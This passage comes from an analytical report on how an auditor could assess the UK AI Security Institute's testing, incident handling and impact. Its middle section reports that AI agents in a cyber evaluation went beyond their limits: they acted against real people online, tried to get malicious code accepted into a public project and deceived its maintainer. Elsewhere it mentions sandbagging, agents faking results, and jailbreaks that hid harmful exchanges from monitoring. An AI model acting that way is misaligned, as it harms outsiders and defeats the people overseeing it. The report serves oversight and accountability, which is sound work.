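AISI understands the problem. In 2025 it published HiBayES, a method of analysis that accounts for how results fall into groups. The auditor needs the result of each attempt, the analysis code, and the plan that staff wrote before they saw the results. A statistician can then repeat the calculation with a different but reasonable model. If the conclusion changes, AISI's report should have warned readers that it could depend on the choice of model.

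### How many planted problems are enough

In a blind test, the auditor checks the whole process at once by planting problems without warning AISI's staff and counting how many they miss. Tests with fake bombs at American airports worked the same way.

Staff who find every planted problem may still have a miss rate well above zero. If they miss a share *p* of problems, the chance that they catch all *n* planted ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided each test is independent of the others. The auditor's 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

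| Problems planted, with none missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Even if AISI's staff found all ten planted problems, they might still be missing a quarter of problems. With 30 planted problems, a single miss would raise the upper limit on the miss rate from 9.5% to about 15%. Larger tests also take much more staff time. If each planted problem took one tester three days, 59 of them would take 177 working days, most of a year for one person.

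The planted problems must also differ from each other. Suppose the auditor plants 60, but they are ten versions each of six tricks, and anyone who knows a trick will spot every version. This is closer to six tests than 60, so the upper limit on the miss rate after a perfect score is about 39%.

The auditor should include clean cases too, since a tester who reports a problem in every model will never miss one.

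### Whether planted problems resemble real ones

The calculation applies only to problems like the planted ones. An auditor can plant only weaknesses that someone has thought of, and the most worrying ones may be those that nobody has imagined. Altering a model to create a weakness may also leave traces that a natural weakness would not, which would make AISI's staff look better at finding weaknesses than they are. But a specialist could also hide a weakness so well that it is harder to find than any natural one, which would make the staff look worse than they are.

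In December 2025, AISI published the results of a game that tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. An auditor could ask to see which planted cases of sandbagging the methods missed, and whether staff changed their normal tests afterwards.

Planting transcripts would be cheaper and probably more realistic. The auditor could take records of agents that really did cheat or exceed their instructions, change the names and details, and mix them in with the transcripts that AISI's staff review. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents of roughly this kind, including escapes from test environments and faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If AISI's staff caught all 44, the upper limit on their miss rate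 would be 6.6%. But somebody noticed these incidents, so they may be easier to spot than the rest. Planted transcripts also test only the reviewers, not whether AISI's tests would have provoked the behaviour.

### The incident of July 2026

An evaluation can give a correct result and still put people outside it at risk. In late July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet.

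The agents were supposed to solve a cyber security challenge inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent went beyond the limits of the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

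No agent had to break out of the sandbox to do this. AISI had given the agents internet access to make the test resemble what a human attacker could do, and had switched off some of the developers' safeguards. This was its standard practice in cyber testing.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). This rate may not reflect a stable tendency of the model, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. If one run can help the next, an auditor should also question the capability scores from those runs.

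AISI's security team found the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but the behaviour had started on 25 July, so it went on for up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

The auditor would be most interested in what AISI knew beforehand. A week before the discovery, AISI had published its account of the broken cyber task, in which an agent used an outside service on the internet to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert. AISI wrote that it had since made its systems more secure, yet agents in cyber tests still had open internet access at the end of the month. Staff may have treated the first episode as a threat to AISI's own systems without considering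 the danger to other people's.

AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within the rules. Nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI also admits that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

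An audit finding would also need to explain why nobody revisited the decision. The auditor should check whether a named person was responsible for it, whether the first alert reached that person, and whether the decision had a review date. The auditor should also ask for the original risk assessment, every later version, and emails from the days after the first alert.

An auditor has to judge this incident by a criterion from before July. AISI's sandboxing guidelines already recommended adjusting the sandbox to suit each evaluation, so it would be fair to hold AISI to that. NIST has since published practices for preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, and the Australian government has issued *Securing AI testing environments*, but an auditor could use these only for future incidents.

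### What AISI changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised three changes before restarting them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs tests. By 1 October it had made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and was resuming most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It described this as the first phase of a longer effort.

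A new control is an output, and the auditor would want to check whether it works. In a safe drill, the auditor could set up a harmless website that is not on AISI's list of permitted addresses and arrange for an agent in a test to try to contact it, without telling the people monitoring the test. The auditor would then record whether the attempt succeeds and how long staff take to stop the run. Detection took up to three days in July and should take minutes after the changes. One successful drill would prove very little, because the formula for planted problems applies here too.

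Tighter controls could also make the results less relevant to real attacks. Attackers have internet access, and an agent without it may score lower even if it is just as capable. If AISI's cyber scores fall after July 2026, the auditor should ask staff to test one older model under both the old and the new controls before anyone concludes that newer models are less dangerous.

### Self-disclosure and its limits

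AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, before going public, and worked with it to notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI published its report and a 35-page technical account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, which is much faster than any performance audit. Other testers, many of whom used similar settings, could check their own systems straight away. The report also includes facts that embarrass AISI, such as its failure to monitor the test.

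An organisation that expects punishment for every admission will make fewer of them, so an auditor should give AISI some credit for its openness. That credit should be limited because the agents had acted in public. People outside AISI had already seen the malicious code and could have traced it, so AISI might have had to explain itself anyway. An incident that nobody outside could have discovered would be a better test of its candour.

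AISI also decided which actions to count, how serious they were, and what caused them. In the same report where it admits to the failures, AISI calls itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". That may be true, but AISI is not the right body to certify it. The law firm Pinsent Masons' Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether incidents of this kind were a stunt to show off the developers' products. This seems unlikely for AISI, which sells no models and had to pause its own work, but outsiders can't rule it out from AISI's account alone.

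They also cannot tell whether there were earlier incidents. In August, AISI said it was searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour, so an auditor should ask what it searched, how, and what it found. Anthropic has published more detail about its own search, which followed four incidents in which a faulty set-up connected its models to the internet during tests. It scanned transcripts for signs of internet access and used its model Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but by the formula above, a search that misses up to 53% of incidents could still find all four at the 95% limit. The miss rate could be even higher if Anthropic designed the search with those four in mind.

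### Who has reviewed the incident from outside

Anthropic has examined the July incident in detail. It and AISI shared findings, let a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts, and published separate analyses on 23 October. The facts they agree on are probably right, because their interests partly conflict: blaming the model would make AISI look better, while blaming the test would favour Anthropic. But neither is an independent reviewer, since Anthropic made the model and AISI depends on Anthropic for access to the next one.

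METR could be one. AISI announced in August that it intended to have METR review the incident, and by October it was sharing transcripts. No result appears to be public as of early December 2026.

Two METR staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. Their report, as reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the places the report identifies. An auditor should look for a similar statement in any review of AISI. Without one, readers can't know whether the review had to leave out something that would have changed their minds.

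METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. AISI cannot provide the training data, because developers do not tell AISI how they train their leading models. Järviniemi and colleagues also lacked this information. They suspect that Mythos 5's safety training worked less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions, but could not confirm this without details of the training, which METR would need to get from Anthropic.

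Even a very good METR review might explain the agents' behaviour without examining AISI's management. AISI was still discussing the review's scope in August. The National Audit Office has the legal right to see the papers needed to judge whether it was reasonable for AISI, a public body, to leave internet access open after the first security alert.

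## Tracing whether evaluations reduced risk

Even if AISI's tests are sound and safely run, an auditor still has to find out whether they have made anyone safer. The auditor can't do this by comparing the harm from AI before and after AISI was created.

### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

The worst harms are too rare for an auditor to judge AISI's effect by counting them over a few years. Suppose a serious AI incident would happen once every ten years on average without AISI, and that AISI halves the rate. The chance of three years passing without an incident would be 74% without AISI and 86% with it, so an auditor who saw no incidents in that time would learn almost nothing about whether AISI had reduced the risk.

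Common harms provide more data, but they have too many other causes for an auditor to isolate an institute's effect. DSIT reports that cyberattacks cost the UK economy nearly £15 billion a year. If AISI prevented £60 million of those losses, enough to cover its planned annual budget, the total would fall by 0.4%. That drop would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in crime.

Developers also improve their safeguards without AISI's help. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes more than 5,000 hours of testing of the company's biological safeguards in addition to AISI's work. Any improvement in those safeguards may therefore be due largely to AISI or hardly at all.

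The models also change. If a safeguard fails half as often but each failure lets a new model do ten times as much damage, risk has not fallen.

### Contribution analysis

Evaluators often use contribution analysis when they have no comparison group. John Mayne developed it around the end of the 1990s, when he worked for Canada's Auditor General. Evaluators use it to judge whether a reasonable person would conclude that the programme helped cause a change, given everything else that was going on. They do not try to calculate the programme's exact share.

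Mayne set out six steps. An auditor could apply them to the claim that AISI made leading models harder to misuse for biological weapons:

1. Define the change and the period. "Models became safer" is too vague, but "attackers needed longer to get past the biological safeguards of these four models" is usable.
2. Write down the results chain from testing to safer models, the assumption behind each link, and the rival explanations. These would include the developer's own testers and its bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws.
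3. Collect the existing evidence for each link and each rival explanation.
4. Write out the case for AISI's contribution and look for its weakest link.
5. Gather new evidence on that link, even if evidence on another would be easier to get.
6. Revise the case, or abandon it if the evidence points elsewhere.

An auditor who skips the fourth step can tell a plausible story about almost any programme. If a chain has five links and each independently has an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain has only a 33% chance.

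### Process tracing

An auditor can use process tracing to test a single link closely. The auditor takes one repair and asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if AISI had caused the repair and if it hadn't.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence into four types. A claim must pass a "hoop test" to survive. For example, if the developer finished the repair before AISI reported the weakness, AISI did not cause it. Passing proves little, because the developer might have been about to make the repair anyway. "Smoking gun" evidence, such as an engineer's note that reads "closing the bypass AISI sent us", strongly supports the claim, though its absence would not refute it. A press release that thanks AISI is a "straw in the wind", which gives only weak support. "Doubly decisive" evidence, such as a complete repair log that shows who first reported the weakness and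 why work on it began, would settle the matter either way.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the type of evidence matters. Suppose the auditor starts with a 50% probability that AISI caused a repair. The engineer's note would turn up 80% of the time if AISI caused the repair and 5% of the time if it didn't, so finding one raises the probability to 94%. The company would issue a press release thanking AISI 90% of the time if AISI caused the repair and 70% of the time if it didn't, because thanking a government is polite and brings good publicity. The press release therefore raises the probability only to 56%.

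The best public case comes from CAISI, the American institute. In July 2025 its staff tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. They initially thought attackers could not exploit either one, but when they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, it worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

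That timing is hard to explain unless CAISI's report prompted the repair. The case is much weaker evidence that CAISI prevented harm, because nobody knows whether a criminal would have found the same combination.

AISI's work with OpenAI took longer and is harder to trace. From May to August 2025, AISI staff attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tested them again. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many kinds of harmful request) to measure and improve its monitoring. These details are better evidence than general praise because they identify what OpenAI did with the findings.

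Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the company's detection system. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of patching the one attack. If that account is right, counting the change as one repair understates its effect.

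Both developers gave the testers help that no attacker would get. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of its safety monitors and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This help makes it less likely that anyone else, including an attacker, would have found the same weaknesses. AISI therefore has a stronger claim to credit for the repairs, but each repair may have prevented less harm. Findings are most valuable when the developer would have missed the weakness but an attacker would have found it.

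### Comparisons that may be possible

An auditor could compare models that the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested with models that it didn't. If the models came from different companies, the results would mostly reflect differences between the companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mainly on the effort a developer puts into them. A developer that invites AISI to test its models may well put a lot of effort into safeguards anyway.

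A fairer comparison would use models from a single developer, some that AISI tested and some that it missed for reasons unrelated to the models. AISI may have missed a few during the 17-day loss of access in autumn 2026 and during the pause in its riskiest cyber tests that summer. Outside specialists could attack both groups without knowing which models AISI had tested.

With three or four models on each side, only a huge difference would mean much. The comparison is also biased against AISI. If a developer applied AISI's earlier findings to every later model, the models AISI did not test would be safer too, and its testing would look useless.

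Auditors may find it easier to compare early access with late access. Suppose developers repair 80% of serious weaknesses before release when AISI has had a model for three weeks, and 20% when it has had the model for three days. Early access probably helped, but a relaxed launch schedule also gives the developer's own testers more time, so the auditor should count only weaknesses that AISI reported and the developer had missed.

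The auditor could also compare how quickly a developer repaired weaknesses before and after AISI told it about them. This comparison can mislead, because weaknesses that the developer repairs early enough never become AISI findings, so the repair rate before notification will look close to zero. To address this, the developer could deposit a sealed list of known weaknesses before AISI hands over its findings. If 40 of AISI's 100 findings are on the list, the developer already knew about at least 40% of them. The developer would have to agree to this, but it would take very little work.

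### Ministers' claims about repairs

In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer to Parliament that AISI's testing had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He made a similar claim when AISI published its trends report, according to Computer Weekly.

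The claim is probably true, since both companies describe repairs that followed government testing. But "addressed" is vague. It could mean that a developer removed the weakness, blocked one version of an attack, or looked at the report and decided that the risk was acceptable. OpenAI writes that it "triaged" AISI's reports (assessed and prioritised them) and that some led to fixes, but it doesn't say how many.

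Some repairs came after release. Anthropic reports that government testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, and CAISI's staff red-teamed ChatGPT Agent when the public was already using it. Late repairs can still be useful, but auditors should count them separately from those made before release.

Other outside testers have had mixed experiences. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, based on his work heading FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release, that developers listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetable for repairs, and don't guarantee to act. AISI may get better treatment because it is part of a government, but an auditor shouldn't assume so.

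The counts also vary enormously. OpenAI mentions more than a dozen reports. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director at the time (Beaumont, 2025), refers to dozens of vulnerabilities from work with OpenAI and Anthropic, and to 62,000 from an exercise with the security company Gray Swan. Dividing AISI's £66 million budget for 2025–26 by 62,000 gives a meaningless figure of just over £1,000 per vulnerability. The 62,000 are probably individual successful attacks, many of which would share a cause, and nobody has published how many led to a repair.

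To credit AISI with a fix, an auditor would need to know whether the developer confirmed the weakness, whether it already knew about it, what it changed and when, and whether the change still worked when retested. Ministers have provided none of this information. They could publish the totals without revealing how any attack works.

### The 40-fold increase in effort

According to AISI's trends report, an expert needed about 40 times as long to break the safeguards of one leading model as those of another released six months earlier.

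For the earlier model, the expert took 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness. The later model took more than seven hours, over 42 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new attack. Both attacks were universal jailbreaks for biological misuse, and they worked 98% and 89% of the time, respectively.

The 40-fold gap is decent evidence that at least one model had much better biological safeguards than an earlier one. It is poor evidence of a general trend, because it comes from only two models, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't name. AISI also reports that progress was uneven. Breaking the safeguards of a single model took 10 minutes for one non-biological request and five hours for biological ones. Breaking those of an open-weight model took 20 minutes. AISI also found differences of about tenfold between recent models from different companies, so if different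 companies made the two models, that could explain some of the 40-fold gap.

A 40-fold increase in the effort needed to jailbreak a model also does not mean that the risk fell to one-fortieth. Seven hours of work would deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded group that had spent two years planning an attack. The time needed can also fall again. *Updates on AISI's work* records that the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An auditor should ask how long that technique would take to jailbreak the later model.

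Another measure, which may be more useful, is how many warnings an attacker sets off in the company's monitoring while looking for a universal attack. OpenAI reports that there were many towards the end of its work with AISI, so an ordinary attacker would probably lose their account before finishing. An auditor could ask how often that happens in practice.

AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of safeguards that several companies added, such as new training methods and real-time monitoring. It doesn't claim to have caused the 40-fold difference. To credit AISI with part of that difference, an auditor would need a list of the safeguard changes made for the later model and the reason for each. If AISI's reports prompted six of ten important changes, and the expert could break the model in an hour with those six switched off, AISI would have a strong case for credit.

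### An invented example

Suppose AISI reports 100 weaknesses in a year. **Every percentage below is invented.** The only real figure is the £60 million budget used later, which is the amount planned for AISI in 2026–27.

| What happens | Share | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| AISI reports a weakness | – | 100 |
| The developer confirms it | 80% | 80 |
| The developer repairs it | 75% | 60 |
| The repair still holds when AISI retests it | 75% | 45 |
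| Nobody else would have found the weakness in time | 60% | 27 |
| The misuse does not move to an unprotected open-weight model | 50% | 13.5 |

The auditor would credit AISI with 27 lasting repairs that would not have happened without it, although AISI could truthfully cite 100 weaknesses or 60 repairs in a press release. If half the misuse then moves elsewhere, the 27 repairs provide the same benefit as 13.5 would if none of it moved.

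AISI's £60 million budget divided by 27 attributable repairs is about £2.2 million per repair, or £4.4 million after allowing for misuse that moves elsewhere. These figures overstate the cost of testing, because the budget also pays for research, grants and advice. If testing used a third of the budget, each repair would cost about £740,000 before allowing for misuse that moves.

Whether £2.2 million is a good price for a repair depends on what the repair prevents. AISI breaks even if it reduces the expected loss by £60 million a year. For an incident that would cost £10 billion, that means cutting the annual probability by 0.6 percentage points, for example from 2% to 1.4%. The cut would have to be 6 points for a £1 billion incident and 0.06 points for a £100 billion incident.

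Observation could not confirm a fall in the probability from 2% to 1.4%, because that would take thousands of years of data. But the auditor can calculate how much each repair would have to contribute and ask specialists whether that is plausible for actual repairs. If 27 repairs must together cut the probability by 0.6 percentage points, each must cut it by about 1 in 4,500 on average. If half the misuse moves elsewhere, only the equivalent of 13.5 repairs reduces the risk, and each must cut the probability by about 1 in 2,250. A reduction of that size might be plausible for fixing a weakness that gave detailed help with a pathogen, but plainly not for blocking a trick that made a chatbot swear.

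An average also doesn't show whether one repair mattered more than all the others combined. That would make cost per repair a poor target, since AISI could halve it within months by reporting twice as many trivial weaknesses.

### The assumptions that matter most

The next table varies one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed. The ranges are also guesses, and they are wider where an auditor would find it harder to get evidence.

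| Assumption | Range | Equivalent repairs (13.5 in the example) | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer confirms the weakness | 60% to 95% | 10.1 to 16.0 | £5.9m to £3.7m |
| Developer repairs it | 50% to 90% | 9.0 to 16.2 | £6.7m to £3.7m |
| Repair holds at retest | 50% to 90% | 9.0 to 16.2 | £6.7m to £3.7m |
| Others would have found it anyway | 80% to 10% | 4.5 to 20.3 | £13.3m to £3.0m |
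| Misuse moves to open-weight models | 90% to 10% | 2.7 to 24.3 | £22.2m to £2.5m |

An auditor could most easily get figures on confirmation, repair and retesting from AISI's files, but these change the estimated reduction in risk by less than a factor of two. Assumptions about what others would have found without AISI change it by a factor of 4.5, and assumptions about movement to open-weight models change it by a factor of nine. An auditor could therefore spend months refining the repair figures and still have little idea how much AISI reduced risk.

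The repair figures are still needed, because if no repair holds up when retested, the benefit is zero whatever happens with open-weight models.

### Testing the assumption about open-weight models

The AI Security Institute's own research helps with the most uncertain number. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

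Suppose a repair to a closed model matters for 12 months, until the developer retires the model, and all attackers switch to an open-weight model on the day one catches up. With a 4-month gap, the repair loses two-thirds of its benefit. With a 7-month gap, it loses about 42%. The 27 attributable repairs would then be equivalent to between 9 and 15.75 repairs that kept their full benefit.

The 50% in the example corresponds to a gap of six months, so it is a reasonable guess for cyber misuse. A six-month gap also fits an American estimate, in which CAISI (2026) judged the overall capabilities of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, to be similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

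Other tests suggest a smaller gap. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), two security companies found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models on some cyber benchmarks. If it also matched them on the tasks attackers care about, repairs to closed models would do very little to stop attackers willing to switch to open ones. AISI also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

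Switching models is also cheap. A long simulated attack that cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI's staff got round this by asking again a few times.

In practice, criminals must switch to open-weight models at different times, if they switch at all. Some don't need the best model and may already use an open-weight one, while others will never bother to set one up. The gap could also widen, since AISI doesn't know whether open-weight developers will match the large jump in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026. AISI warns against applying its estimate to other subjects, so an auditor would need a separate one for biology.

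Better evidence would come from real attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) collects reports of AI-assisted attacks, and an auditor could ask how many involved open-weight models and whether any attackers had tried a closed model first.

Even if every attacker eventually switches, a four-month delay can be useful. AISI calls this kind of delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare for an ability before criminals can easily use it. Its value depends on how defenders use the time.

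### Warnings, delays, tools and standards

AISI's warnings can reduce risk even if no developer repairs anything, and they may turn out to matter more than the repairs AISI prompts. On 1 December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about the most difficult cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) it has built. Both OpenAI models broke into the range in every completed run, although its designers had planted no way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

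The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The link from AISI's test to the NCSC's advice is about as clear as such links get, but whether anyone followed the advice is a separate question. To check, an auditor could scan the public-facing systems of 200 organisations now and repeat the scan in three months, though some of them would have tightened their security without the advice.

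Beyond giving advice, government officials used advanced AI models to search the public code of nine departments and found and patched more than 400 flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*. By October, two pilots had helped to find and fix over 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). These repairs protect against attackers whatever model they use, even if they switch to an open-weight one.

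AISI can't claim credit for all 1,000, because the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC runs with the science department, organised the searches. The UK government's case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, cites AISI's evaluations as evidence that the models were improving, so AISI may have helped to persuade officials to start the searches. But Anthropic had itself announced that Mythos was dangerously good at finding flaws, and officials might have acted on that alone. The auditor should look for the paper that proposed the pilots and check whose evidence it relied on.

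A delayed release is harder to spot, because companies seldom publish their original launch dates. The auditor could ask a developer for its internal schedule and check whether the launch date moved soon after AISI sent a bad result. A delay helps if the developer uses the time to repair the model or defenders use it to prepare, but it helps much less if a rival launches a similar model a week later.

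Shared tools and standards spread the benefit more widely. If another country's institute finds a serious weakness using Inspect, AISI's testing software, AISI deserves some credit. How much depends on what the other institute would have used instead, which could be asked in a short survey of users. The effect of standards will take longer to judge. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said that AISI would have a significant role in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards. AISI published its initial view the same afternoon, so there has been little time for any effect.

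AISI also works on the open-weight problem. In October 2026 it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it. If a developer adopted a lasting version of this safeguard, it might do more good than dozens of repairs to closed models.

### False reassurance

An institute could also increase risk by making people feel safer than they are.

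Suppose that 20 of every 100 models have a dangerous weakness, and that AISI's tests catch 16 of them with no false alarms. Of the 84 models that pass, 4 are dangerous, or about 5%. A business that uses only models that passed cuts its risk per model from 20% to about 5%. But if it then trusts those models with five times as many of its systems, its total risk is slightly higher than before, because the testing cut the risk per model by a factor of only 4.2.

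Repairs can mislead in the same way. In the invented example, developers repaired 60 weaknesses, but only 45 of the repairs held. Until AISI retested them, everyone would have believed the other 15 were gone. A weakness that people wrongly believe is fixed may be more dangerous than one they are still watching.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that safety institutes around the world use different tests, and that some critics therefore don't accept these tests as a basis for declaring a model safe or unsafe. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists building trust among the government's reasons for publishing. Building trust in AISI's measurements is a fine aim, but it becomes risky if people take it to mean trust in the models.

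To its credit, AISI's own publications are not very reassuring. It has reported universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested. Short summaries of its work are more likely to mislead. A reader who hears that AISI and developers find and fix vulnerabilities could easily assume that they fix all of them.

An auditor could check for this fairly cheaply by asking officials who buy AI systems whether they relied on AISI's testing, what they thought it had established, and which of their own checks they dropped as a result. The auditor could also ask developers to show whether they cut their own testing once AISI took part, and compare ministers' statements with the test reports behind them. If AISI wrote that a safeguard held for seven hours and a minister told the public that the model was secure, AISI should have asked for a correction.

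## What performance audits have been shown to change

An audit of AISI would cost public money and take up staff time that could go to testing models, so it is worth doing only if audits change something. Auditors publish impressive figures for their own impact, but the independent evidence is more limited, and much of it comes from asking audited officials what they thought of the audit.

### How the NAO arrives at £24 for every £1

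According to the NAO's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), the office's work brought financial benefits of £2.6 billion in 2025. That was about £24 for every £1 of its net spending in 2025–26, against a target of £15.

A benefit can be a saving, extra revenue, a better service for the same money, or a gain to people outside government. Before claiming a benefit, the NAO's staff need evidence that their work helped cause the change. They deduct the cost of making the change where they can measure it. They then claim 100% of the benefit if the audited body would not otherwise have acted, 50% if the NAO encouraged a body that may already have intended to act, and 25% if the NAO only added momentum to work already under way.

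A change worth £100 million can therefore add £100 million, £50 million or £25 million to the total, depending on what officials would have done without the audit, which nobody can observe. The audited body confirms that the data and calculations are reasonable, but a panel of senior NAO staff decides whether the audit caused the change and how much credit to claim. Crowe, the accountancy firm that audits the NAO, reviewed the 2025 claims and found them reasonable given the NAO's method and assumptions, so its review supports the arithmetic much more strongly than the assumptions.

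HM Treasury did not agree to two of the largest savings claimed by the National Audit Office (NAO): £464 million from cutting a tax relief for people who sell their businesses, and £171 million from cutting one for small companies' research. The Treasury and the tax authority objected that these savings came from a policy change that Parliament had legislated. The NAO maintains that its work over several years informed the policy, along with the work of the Committee of Public Accounts, the MPs who take evidence on NAO reports.

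Another £443 million comes from comparing the government's energy bills support with its COVID-19 grants to businesses. It lost an estimated 0.7% of the energy support to fraud and error, against 4.6% of the grants. Officials had used the NAO's published lessons from the pandemic when they designed the energy schemes, so the NAO estimated what those schemes would have lost at a similar rate to the COVID-19 ones. It acknowledges that the comparison is not precise. Much of the energy support reached households as an automatic discount from their supplier, which is harder to claim fraudulently than a business grant, so although the audits probably helped, the size of their effect is unknown.

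| Claims included | Total for 2025 | Per £1 of net cost |
|---|---|---|
| All | £2,617 million | £24 |
| All except the two that the Treasury disputes | £1,982 million | £18 |
| All except those two and the energy bills estimate | £1,539 million | £14 |

The NAO would still have beaten its target without the disputed claims, but not without the energy claim as well.

More than four-fifths of the total comes from recurring benefits, some of which the NAO spreads over as many as nine years. The £24 therefore compares the results of many years' audits with the cost of one year's. The total also mixes savings with transfers. When ministers cut a tax relief, the Treasury gains what business owners lose. The NAO also counts £31 million from correcting underpaid state pensions, which moves money from the Treasury to pensioners. Both changes may be right, but their sum does not measure how much better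 off the country is.

### GAO's few very large savings

GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for the year to September 2026 gives the agency's financial benefits as $62.5 billion. The 2025 edition gives $62.7 billion for the previous year, or $68 for every dollar Congress invested.

GAO deducts the cost of making each change from the benefits it claims, and it generally claims no more than five years of benefits. Its staff must document a cause-and-effect relationship between their work and the benefit. They take most of their estimates from outside sources, such as the agency that made the change or the Congressional Budget Office, which makes it harder for GAO to exaggerate the benefits of its work.

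The four largest savings that GAO lists for 2026 make up $36.4 billion, or 58%, of the total. The biggest, $16.1 billion, came from new rules for trial projects in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. GAO (2026) had claimed $15.7 billion from the same source the year before. Another $10.1 billion came from Congress reducing the Department of Energy's authority to make loans, because the department was unlikely to use all of it. If officials would never have lent the money, the real saving may be much smaller.

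Because a few items account for so much of the savings, GAO's return for each dollar varies widely from year to year. It was $93 in 2021 and $68 in 2025, against a ten-year average of $116. The drop doesn't show that GAO's auditors became much worse at their jobs. Nor does comparing GAO's $68 with the NAO's £24 show that GAO is the better office. The two follow different rules, and the American government spends several times as much as the British one, so advice of the same quality can save more.

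A successful audit of AISI might barely affect either office's totals. GAO acknowledges that a large share of its recommendations bring benefits that can't credibly be given a monetary value, such as improved national security. It records these separately and counted 1,296 of them in 2026. In 2025, nearly half were in public safety and security. Counting them is more honest than inventing a value, but a count doesn't show how large each benefit is. Getting AISI to retest every serious weakness could count as one benefit, as could a small improvement to an agency's paperwork.

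### Why an adopted recommendation is not an improved outcome

An auditor's implementation rate is the share of its recommendations that audited bodies carry out. The NAO made 1,716 recommendations between April 2019 and March 2025. The government accepted 96% of them at least in part and had carried out 69%, up from 60% in the previous annual report. GAO reports a rate of 77% for 2025, just short of its 80% target.

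GAO and the NAO measure implementation differently, so GAO's higher rate does not mean that American officials are more likely to follow recommendations. The NAO's figure includes recommendations from the last few months of the period, which officials had barely had time to act on. GAO measures the share of a single year's recommendations that agencies have fully carried out five years later.

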